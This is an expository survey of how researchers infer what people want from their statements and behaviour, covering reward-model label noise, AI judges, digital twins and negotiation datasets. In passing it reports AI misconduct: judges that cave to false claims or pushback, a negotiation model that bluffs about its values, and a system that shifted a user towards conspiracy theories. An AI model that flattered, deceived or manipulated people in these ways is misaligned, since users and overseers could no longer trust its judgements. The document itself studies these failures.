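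People agree less when they have to choose between several ordinary explanations. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the routes of simulated characters, one of whom set off towards a café but went into a doughnut shop on the way. These judges had already seen the character go to the café twice, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. Other judges, who hadn't seen those trips and wrote their own explanations, more often said that the character preferred that shop or hadn't known about a closer one. When a further 50 people judged the character who chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, 54% said that the character preferred the café. Evans and colleagues say this majority matches their model, but it was 27 people to 23.

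When a dieter eats cake, one friend may think the dieter has a weak will, while another may think the dieter is happy eating cake and talks about losing weight only because a doctor recommended it. A developer can safely ignore absurd explanations, but still has to choose between these two, and shared assumptions may not settle which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar disagreements, including a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

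The theorem therefore gives little reason to stop learning from behaviour, but researchers should write down what a dataset assumes about people's mistakes, because more observations of the same kind can't test that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the more basic idea that a reward function can represent what people want at all, since people construct some preferences as they go and hold some values that they can't measure on a common scale.

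### When more use means less satisfaction

Online platforms use behaviour to infer what people want on an enormous scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away.

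In their model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a considered side, "system 2". After each post or video, the impulsive side may want one more, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
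- q is the chance that the considered side is still interested after each item.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

The considered side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. The user then views another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, each of which wastes time worth W. If the user visits at all,

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

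The user stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants to see five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to stop viewing.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

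A platform that tried to maximise viewing would choose the fourth row, where the user gains nothing from the visit. If it went past that row, its most engaged user would suddenly quit.

Suppose instead that the platform makes its content more interesting, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875. The user views eight items and gains 8. The platform would also record eight items in the third row of the table, where the user benefits only a quarter as much. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed.

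Viewing time can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. Someone may watch a long series of repair videos because no short one explains the repair. But viewing time is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very hard to stop watching and all the content is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

To find out which kind of content it has, a platform needs evidence from outside the session. It can ask users whether they were satisfied and check whether satisfaction rises with session length. It can look for a change that makes visits longer but less frequent. It can also suggest a break mid-session. If many users leave right away, impulse was probably keeping them there.

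Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the viewing data can't confirm it. It seems right for the guest who wants the host to take the crisps away, and less obviously right for someone who thinks they ought to watch documentaries but thoroughly enjoys an evening of comedies.

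The argument gets some support from real Twitter feeds, where engagement was a weak guide to what users said they wanted and a misleading one for political tweets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used tweets collected from 806 users' feeds in February 2023. It compared tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked to maximise engagement with the latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

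But people's stated wishes were slanted too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by how much the user said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed feeds that put engagement ahead of quality. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one.

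### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people who want an AI system to act for them should describe what they want or let it see their past choices. They recruited American adults through Prolific and analysed data from 267, after excluding six who wrote useless instructions and 23 who had pasted in text.

Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Two were easy, five were hard, and six could reveal well-known departures from standard economic theory. The participant then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while writing it. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on their own new choices or on an agent's, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

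Ellis and Huang gave the 13 earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and the written prompt to another. Each copy then predicted the new choices.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
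| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The difference between choices and prompts was statistically significant but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Claude scored 65% knowing nothing about the participant. The prompt added 6 points to that score and the choices added 9, so the difference looks larger when compared with these gains.

Just two choices could be as useful as a prompt if they came from the hard questions or from those designed to reveal departures from theory. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the individual.

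Ellis and Huang conclude that participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude's prompts did significantly better than participants' prompts and about as well as the choices themselves, so the preferences can evidently be expressed in text. However, Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and participants' averaged 239, so some participants may have been unwilling to write more rather than unable. Prompts that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote from the choices were no better than participants' own, at 71%. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's prompts instead, so the weakness was in the prompts it had written.

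Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage for people who often departed from *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the decision. Participants who showed no such patterns were about equally predictable from their choices and their prompts. Each additional pattern reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to describe, though a person's choices can still reflect them.

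Participants couldn't tell which method suited them. Before making their new choices, they had to decide which record an agent should use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better record, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the record they believed was at least as good as the other, but they were often wrong. So a developer can't solve the problem by letting people choose how to communicate.

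When the two records conflict, an agent's actions could also depend on which company's model the person uses. Ellis and Huang gave agents both records and looked at the cases where the prompt and the choices had led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

Ellis and Huang used participants' later choices as the ground truth. This is reasonable for predicting what people will choose, but it can't show which method better captures goals that their choices don't reflect. If the same experiment were run with the dieter, the past choices would show cake on most evenings, the prompt would be "help me skip dessert", and the new choices would be mostly cake again. The agent that relied on past choices would score higher because it repeated the dieter's mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and choices differ, for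 example because they give too much weight to the present, their true preferences may be unclear.

The same problem could affect the lotteries. Someone might write "always take the higher average payment" because they want to stop being nervous about risk, then choose nervously again in the second round, and the test would count their prompt as wrong. Such cases are probably rarer with lotteries than with cake, since lotteries involve less temptation and nobody had much reason to be embarrassed. So the result is good evidence that choices can convey attitudes to risk more efficiently than short instructions do. It is much weaker evidence about diets, careers or other areas where people act in ways they wish they didn't.

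### When statements and behaviour correct each other

Statements and behaviour are most useful together when different things distort each of them. A dieter's appetite affects what they eat much more than what they say about it the next morning, so their statement can show that eating cake was a lapse. Behaviour can also cast doubt on a statement, as when an adviser claims to choose the cheapest fund but their sales follow every change in commission.

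A disagreement doesn't show which record is wrong, though. Most people would believe what the dieter says despite their behaviour, but would trust the adviser's behaviour more than their words, because they know something about the incentives. The dieter has little to gain by pretending to want to lose weight, whereas the adviser could lose their job by admitting that they want money. If the dieter's insurer offered a discount to people who were trying to lose weight, the dieter's words would be less convincing.

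Agreement between the two records is reassuring only if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Suppose each person has one of two possible goals, and each record is wrong for 20% of people. If the errors are independent, the records will agree for 68% of people, including 4% for whom both are wrong, so about 6% of the matches will be false. If both records are wrong for the same people, they will always agree, and 20% of the matches will be false.

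A mistaken belief can cause this kind of shared error. A client who wrongly thinks that fund B is risky will avoid it and say they don't want it. Both records will suggest that the client dislikes fund B, even though it would give them the safety they want. Social pressure can cause the error too. If an employer monitors both the staff survey and attendance at the Friday drinks, an employee who hates the drinks may praise them and turn up every week. A person's clicks and answers will also agree if an AI system has changed what they want, as happened when one converted Bob to conspiracy theories.

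## What happens when a model is trained on or tested against these records?

Developers rarely know which of their records are wrong, so they train and test models on all of them. The harm depends on the kind of error as well as the amount. Random errors make a model's predictions of what people prefer less certain, while systematic errors can make those predictions confident but wrong. A test won't detect systematic errors if its answer key contains them too.

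### When labels flip at random

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, but each has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong button. An annotator can end up voting for A by preferring A and clicking correctly, or by preferring B and clicking wrongly. If p is the share who prefer A and e is the flip rate, the expected share of votes for A is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Here that is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Reply A gets fewer votes than it should but still wins easily. With enough votes, the more popular reply will win at any flip rate below 50%. At 50%, the formula gives 0.5 whatever people prefer, so the votes contain no information about their preferences.

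A reward model trained on these votes would learn the right order but underestimate the difference. In the standard formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20, and a 74% preference to only 1.05. A developer who knew the flip rate e could recover the true share by subtracting e from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an equivalent correction for training, and suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. But the correction also magnifies chance variation, so the developer would need about six times as many votes to estimate the 90% as precisely as if no votes were flipped.

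The flip rate may also differ between comparisons, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes. Suppose 90% of people prefer one of two long replies but flip their votes 30% of the time, because long replies are tiring to read. For two short replies, 75% prefer one and only 5% of votes flip. The preferred long reply would get 66% of the votes, and the preferred short reply would get 72.5%. Both would rightly win, but the developer would wrongly conclude that people agree more about the short replies.

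### When the errors lean one way

Suppose 100 annotators compare a reply that contains a crude joke with a polite one. Sixty of them think the crude reply is better, but 20 of these vote for the polite one because they expect the researchers to approve. The other 40 annotators all vote for the polite reply, which they prefer, so the crude reply loses by 40 votes to 60.

As before, 20% of these votes are wrong. If 20% of all the annotators had clicked wrongly at random, the crude reply would have won with about 56 votes. But a few errors can overturn a majority when they all go against it. Here ten people, or one in six of those who prefer the crude reply, would be enough to produce a tie. In the study of female soldiers, a third of the smokers denied smoking, though people may be less embarrassed about liking a crude joke.

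More annotators wouldn't fix a systematic error like this. The correction for random flips would make the estimate worse, lowering it from 40% to (0.40 − 0.20)/0.60 ≈ 33% when the true figure is 60%. To correct the votes, a developer has to know how often people misreport and in which direction.

### How many wrong labels can a reward model tolerate?

Wu tested the effect of randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, whose training set contains 160,800 comparisons, each with one reply labeled chosen and the other rejected. Wu swapped the labels in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Wu tested the models on another 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

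Wu's main measure was the *reward margin*, which is how much higher a model scores the chosen reply than the other one, on average. Swapping about 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and swapping about 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy, the standard measure, is the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. It changed much less, as these results for the smaller model show.

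| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons in which the model's favourite changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The flip formula explains much of this. Random label flips shrink a reply's lead long before they reverse it, and accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the lead. A halved margin may also be less serious than it sounds, because if every score halved, a developer who used the scores only to pick the best of several replies would still pick the same one. The changes in which reply scored highest are better evidence of damage, though some would probably have occurred if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels from a different random starting point.

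Wu also tested how the damaged reward models affected the replies a user would see. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the replies it scored highest. Wu then scored these selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. Replies selected by a model trained on the original labels scored 0.335 points higher than random replies. With half the labels swapped, the improvement was effectively zero.

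The damaged model still gave its own picks higher and higher scores as it had more replies to choose from. Any scoring method would produce this pattern, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight. The result is a useful warning against judging a model's picks by the scores it used to pick them. The final scores don't show whether people would have liked the picks, because they came from a model trained on HH-RLHF.

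With half the labels swapped, the model's scores tended to rise with the length of the reply (rank correlation 0.39). A model that can't learn from its labels what people prefer may rely on something superficial instead.

In another test, Wu reversed either the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winner or the 30% that were closest. Reversing the clear ones changed the smaller model's choice in 23% of test comparisons, and reversing the close ones changed it in 40%. Wu concludes that errors on close comparisons are more harmful, which is worrying because people probably make more mistakes on them. But Wu reversed all of the close comparisons, which is more like a systematic error than the mistakes of a confused annotator, who would get only some of them wrong.

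Wu chose what percentage of labels to swap, so those percentages don't estimate how often real annotators are wrong. The 91% of swapped replies that went unreported in Wu's experiment with annotators doesn't estimate this either, because the replies were swapped after people had chosen. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before any were swapped. If 12% were wrong, randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels would bring the total to about 24%. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than the two Wu trained and might tolerate more wrong labels.

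### Can AI judges replace the annotators?

Some developers use AI models instead of people to compare replies. Wu tested fifteen such judges from eight companies on 200 comparisons. Each model picked a reply and explained why. Wu then falsely told the model it had picked the other reply and asked what made that one better.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. But the models could still see their original explanations. When Wu had them start with a choice but no explanation, four models became significantly worse at noticing the error. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models noticed the error almost every time with or without an explanation.

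The models were much easier to sway with open disagreement. Wu correctly stated which reply the model had picked, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This result covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

AI judges usually work without anyone arguing with them, so 91.4% is not an error rate for ordinary AI labelling. A model might judge correctly at first and still change its answer when challenged. All fifteen models are also well behind the best available in late 2026. Even a judge that never changed its answer when challenged would only be estimating what people want. If it had been trained on the votes on the crude joke, it could confidently repeat the annotators' misreporting.

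### A test that ranks the worse model first

Errors in test data can be just as misleading. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have a stigmatised goal, such as staying in a marriage for the money. Of the 300 who have it, 180 deny it. The other 700 truthfully say they don't have it, so the researcher records 120 "yes" answers and 880 "no" answers.

| Model | Score against statements | Score against true goals |
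|---|---|---|
| Identifies every true goal | 82% | 100% |
| Predicts every statement, including the denials | 100% | 82% |
| Always answers "no" | 88% | 70% |

As in the earlier example of the 100 advisers, a model that correctly identifies everyone's true goal scores lower than even a model that gives the same answer for everyone.

Random errors in the answer key do less harm. On yes-or-no questions, they affect a model's score the same way they affect votes. If 20% of the recorded answers flip at random, a perfect model scores 80% on average and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. The answer key can also depend on whose answers the developer keeps. For example, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on some PluriHarms prompts.

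### Dividing by people's own consistency

People often change their answers, as they did in 6% to 20% of the kidney comparisons, so it seems unfair to expect a model to predict every answer correctly. Researchers therefore often compare a model's accuracy with *self-consistency*, the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested simulations of 1,052 Americans. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. They answered the same questions again two weeks later. A language model read each person's interview and predicted their first set of answers. It was right 68.85% of the time, while people's second answers matched their first 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by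 the second gives an adjusted score of 85%.

In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 questions that closely resembled the interview questions, and gave the model each person's other survey answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and built *digital twins*, simulations of particular people based on detailed information about them.

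| | Park and colleagues (revised) | Toubia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| People's self-consistency | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Adjusted score | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy without personal information | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Adjusted score without personal information | 75% | 72% |

The adjusted scores look close to perfect partly because a model can score high without any knowledge of the individual, as the last row shows. In Park and colleagues' study, a model could get 75% by always giving the most common answer. In Toubia and colleagues' study, random guesses got 72%, partly because a near miss on a numerical question earned most of the credit. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between these baselines and self-consistency that the simulations closed, which was about two thirds in Park and colleagues' study and about 56% in Toubia and colleagues'.

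Those are still substantial gains, and Park and colleagues did slightly better (75.2%) with a smaller model trained on participants' answers. After designing the study and collecting the data, several of these researchers founded or took a stake in companies that develop such simulations.

### Why consistency can't reveal a lie

Self-consistency accounts for unstable answers but not for answers that are wrong in the same way each time. If the 180 people who denied the stigmatised goal deny it again two weeks later, and everyone else repeats the truth, self-consistency is 100%. If instead nobody wants to hide anything, but everyone has an 18% chance of answering wrongly each time, people will give the same answer twice when they are right both times or wrong both times, which happens 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time.

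| | 180 people always deny the goal | Everyone errs at random 18% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model that knows every true goal | 82% | 82% |
| People's self-consistency | 100% | 70% |
| Adjusted score | 82% | 116% |

A perfect model's adjusted score varies widely with the kind of errors people make. When the errors are random, the adjustment overcorrects. The score can exceed 100% because a match between the model and the person requires only one of the person's answers to be right, whereas self-consistency usually requires both to be right. A good enough model can therefore score higher than self-consistency, which researchers treat as a ceiling. When people misstate their goal consistently, the adjustment changes nothing, and the model still appears to be wrong for 18% of people.

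For personality scores, the revised study by Park and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using the standard correction for unreliability, which raised the correlation between simulated and reported personality from 0.86 to 0.88. But under this correction, an answer counts as reliable if people repeat it, even if it is false. Someone who always overstates their conscientiousness will have a very reliable score, and a simulation that reproduces that score will be counted as accurate.

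Self-consistency also depends on the time between the two surveys. People may remember their answers after two weeks, but over two years some will really change their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that because of these changes, human consistency understates how reliable the answers were. Dividing a model's score by that consistency would then make the model look better than it is.

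### Do digital twins know the individual?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave Toubia and colleagues' twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to join 19 new studies and compared the participants' answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
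|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The detailed answers improved the correlation but hardly affected accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose two advisers rate the importance of commission at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5. But only the second model correctly predicts which adviser cares more about commission. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and none of the versions of the twins that Peng and colleagues tested, including some built on newer models, raised it above 0.232.

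Park and colleagues' revised simulations captured individuals better than Peng and colleagues' twins did. The simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about that person 64% of the time, whereas the twins were closer to the uninformed simulation than to the person. The newer model may explain part of the difference. The task was also easier, because Park and colleagues predicted some survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked people about new situations.

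The correlations in Peng and colleagues' studies were lower for questions with a clearly more socially desirable answer. They saw some signs that the twins gave that answer more often than people did. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) likewise describes models giving approved answers instead of representative ones. A simulation is hard to judge when people also give approved answers instead of true ones. If an adviser and their twin both deny being influenced by commission, their agreement counts as a success whether or not the denial is true.

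A simulation can also describe a group accurately while misdescribing many of its members. Suppose 300 of 1,000 advisers care mainly about commission, and a model picks 300 advisers at random and gives them that label. The model gets the percentage exactly right but mislabels about 420 advisers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Digital twins could reproduce average results in behavioural experiments while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Researchers can correct a wrong average by questioning a smaller sample of real people, but this can't supply the information about individuals that the twins lack.

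The averages may also be wrong. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Park and colleagues' participants played five games with real money at stake, making choices such as how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that predicted the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Simulations based on demographic details were off by 0.27, and those based on both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. Hours of interview and survey answers therefore gave no advantage in predicting what people did with money. People's choices were fairly stable, changing by an average of 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture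 the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake.

### When it makes sense to predict what people say

Sometimes a developer wants to predict the statement itself. A polling company may want to know how many people will tell an interviewer that they support a tax. A survey team may want to find confusing questions before paying real respondents. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) investigates this second use. For these purposes, a model should predict the 180 denials, because real respondents will make them.

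Statements can also matter more than the motives behind them. If a client tells an AI assistant never to invest in tobacco, it should follow the instruction whether the client cares about public health or only wants to impress a friend. The client's words are therefore a valid ground truth for testing whether the assistant understood the instruction.

Using the same model for a different purpose can cause problems. Suppose a firm builds a model of each of its advisers from a staff survey, and the models predict the advisers' answers almost perfectly. The firm could sensibly use them to draft next year's survey. But if it used them to find out which advisers put commission before clients, it would clear everyone who had denied doing so, whether or not they had told the truth.

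## How can a dataset be designed to expose its own errors?

To tell honest denials from false ones, a firm needs something to compare its advisers' answers with. Researchers running an experiment can assign people a goal and so know the right answer from the start. Outside the laboratory, they must rely on documents and on questions that make a wrong answer likely to contradict something else.

### Paying people to want something

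Vernon Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) set out the standard method for giving people a goal, which economists call *induced value*. A researcher sells participants tokens that are worthless outside the experiment and promises to buy them back at fixed prices. Suppose a participant can redeem the first token for £10, the second for £7 and the third for £4. If tokens cost £6 each, buying two earns the participant £4 + £1 = £5, and buying a third would lose £2. The researcher therefore knows how many tokens this participant should want at any price, and can compare that number with what the participant says or does.

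In a later chapter, Smith points out that shares and banknotes also get their value from the rights they carry. Investors would have no reason to buy a stock that gave them no claim on the company's earnings. But the method has limits, because participants may find the task tedious, enjoy winning for its own sake, or care how much other people earn. The researcher assigns an incentive, which becomes a goal only if the participant decides to pursue it.

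### Negotiating over hats and firewood

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each one, two people negotiated how to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each person was assigned values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and could not see the other person's values. The dataset contains these values, the messages and the final division. People reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average. In 76.9% of deals, neither person could have scored more without the other scoring less.

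Lewis and colleagues then trained models on the dialogues. A model that only imitated people averaged 4.7 points against human partners, who averaged 5.8. A second model also practised against the first and planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation. It averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, but reached a deal only 57.2% of the time.

The recorded values also exposed bluffing. In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to a model and the books were worth nothing to it, but it asked for both. It later gave up the books, kept the hats and scored all 10 points. Someone who read only the messages would think it had made a concession.

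*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) made the task more lifelike by having participants play neighbours at a campsite who had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The researchers randomly ranked the supplies for each participant, and each package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. The dataset contains 1,030 dialogues between 846 people, and records how satisfied participants were with the result and how much they liked their partners.

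Before negotiating, participants had to think of reasons for the priorities they had been randomly assigned. One participant, whose top priority was water, wrote that the group liked to go on runs. Many drew on their own camping trips, so their reasons sound natural. But a developer who treated these reasons as the causes of people's preferences would be training a model on explanations that people thought of after receiving their priorities.

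Satisfaction was a poor guide to success. Its correlation with points was 0.38, so points accounted for only about 14% of the variation in satisfaction. Some participants scored badly but were content because they thought their partner had good reasons for wanting the supplies.

Chawla and colleagues also had three experts label the persuasion strategies in 396 of the dialogues. Their best model identified all the strategies correctly in 70% of messages, compared with about 40% for a model that always answered "none". These scores measure how well a model recognises strategies such as appealing to fairness, not how well it infers people's priorities.

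### Players who labelled their own lies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they have many chances to lie. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published a dataset of twelve games with 17,289 messages. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. A model that used the conversation and the balance of power detected lies nearly as well as the players did.

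Only the sender knows whether a message was meant to deceive, so a self-report is the best evidence available here. But *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which used the dataset to study deception in negotiations, found lies about planned moves in fewer than 1.7% of messages, so a model could miss all of them and still be over 98% accurate.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) analysed 24 later games in which people played with Cicero, an AI system built by Meta. People labelled 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Recipients suspected that 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people were lies, so either they were too suspicious or senders left some lies unlabelled.

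Players suspected Cicero's messages about twice as often as other people's, yet the researchers detected more broken commitments from people. A broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie, since a player can promise sincerely and then change plans. The player's move shows that they broke the promise, and the player's own label, if honest, can show whether they already planned to break it when they made it.

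### Does an assigned goal tell us about a real one?

Participants need a reason to pursue the goal they receive. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per negotiation, plus 5 cents for the maximum score, so someone who couldn't get the maximum had no financial reason to prefer 7 points to 5. Chawla and colleagues gave participants a better incentive by paying 8.33 cents for every point, on top of a $2 base payment.

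People also bring their own goals to an experiment. In Lewis and colleagues' study, participants often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a model that would not compromise. The values they were assigned can't explain this, but pride or a sense of fairness could.

The larger problem is that assigned goals lack most of the features that make real goals hard to record. Participants know their goal because they can see it on the screen. It exists before anyone asks about it, and it stays the same throughout the negotiation. Participants can still lie about it, so these datasets are a good test of whether a model can infer what people want when they have a reason to hide it. But a model that passed could still fail with an adviser who has never noticed that a commission influences their advice, or who had no clear goal until a researcher asked.

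### Checking incentives against documents

Researchers can't assign a working adviser's goals, but they can often document the incentives without asking the adviser. The commission on each fund is in the contract, and the amount the firm paid is in the payroll records.

*Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes Open Payments, a public register that since 2013 has listed payments and gifts worth over $10 that companies give to US doctors. Many other countries let doctors opt out of such registers. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 55% of company payments to doctors appear under an individual's name.

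*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2026) compared Open Payments with what surgeons disclosed at a professional society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of the 683 authors who could be checked, 165 had received more than $10,000 from industry in the two years before the meeting. Only 83 of them disclosed any potential conflict of interest. The other 82 said they had none, said they had no "relevant" ones, or didn't mention the subject. Some of the 83 also left out companies that had paid them.

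Chhabra and colleagues emphasise that most of the 683 authors disclosed properly and only 12% had large undisclosed payments, but about three quarters had no large payments to disclose.

Other specialties have similar gaps. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) looked at 149 doctors who had helped write eye-care guidelines and declared no financial interests. The register listed payments to 81 of them (54%). Some of these payments may have been small, since the register includes gifts worth little more than $10.

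A mismatch doesn't prove that a doctor hid something. The presenter was responsible for the disclosure slide at the surgeons' meetings, so some omissions may have been the presenter's fault rather than a co-author's. A surgeon may also have thought that a payment had nothing to do with the talk. The register also contains errors. It lists Madan, one of the three researchers, as receiving payments that probably went to someone with the same name.

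### Why a payment doesn't establish a motive

Even a perfect register of payments would show only what a doctor received. *The Elephant in the Operating Room* cites evidence that doctors who accept a single sponsored meal prescribe more of the sponsor's drug. They may be returning a favour, they may have learned something useful at the meal, or the company may have invited doctors who already liked the drug. Payments can also cover travel, training or expert advice.

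Seeing what happens when an incentive changes is more informative. Suppose advisers recommend fund A to 80% of clients. The firm then equalises commissions across funds in its northern offices, and the share there falls to 55%. In the southern offices, where commissions didn't change, it falls to 75%. If the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the commission accounted for about 20 percentage points of the northern recommendations.

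This is good evidence that the commission influenced advisers as a group. It doesn't show which clients would have received different advice, or whether any adviser was trying to earn more.

### One record for the adviser

Suppose a researcher wants to record why an adviser recommended fund A on 3 March. The client invested £20,000, which earned the adviser £1,000, whereas fund B would have paid the adviser £200. A record might contain the following.

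| Field | Entry | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "What were you trying to achieve for this client?" | Whether other wordings get different answers | Which wording gets the true answer |
| Date | Sale on 3 March, answer on 5 March | Whether the answer came before or after a change, such as new commissions | What the adviser forgot in between |
| Stakes | £800 more for recommending fund A; possible dismissal for admitting that this mattered | Reasons to favour fund A and to hide it | Whether the adviser acted on them |
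| Audience | A university researcher; the employer can't see the answer | Whether answers depend on who will see them | What the adviser would hide from anyone |
| Stated goal | "Steady growth" | Contradictions with other fields | Whether it is true |
| Confidence | 90 out of 100 | Doubts that the adviser is willing to admit | A confident mistake |
| "Don't know" option | Offered but not chosen | Some cases in which the adviser had no goal in mind | A goal made up to answer the question |
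| Later behaviour | Fund A recommended to 16 of 20 similar clients before commissions became equal, and 8 of 20 afterwards | Recommendations that follow the money | Whether the adviser noticed |
| Colleague's view | "Didn't mention fund B's lower fees to the client" | Facts that the adviser left out | A motive that the colleague couldn't see or also wants to hide |
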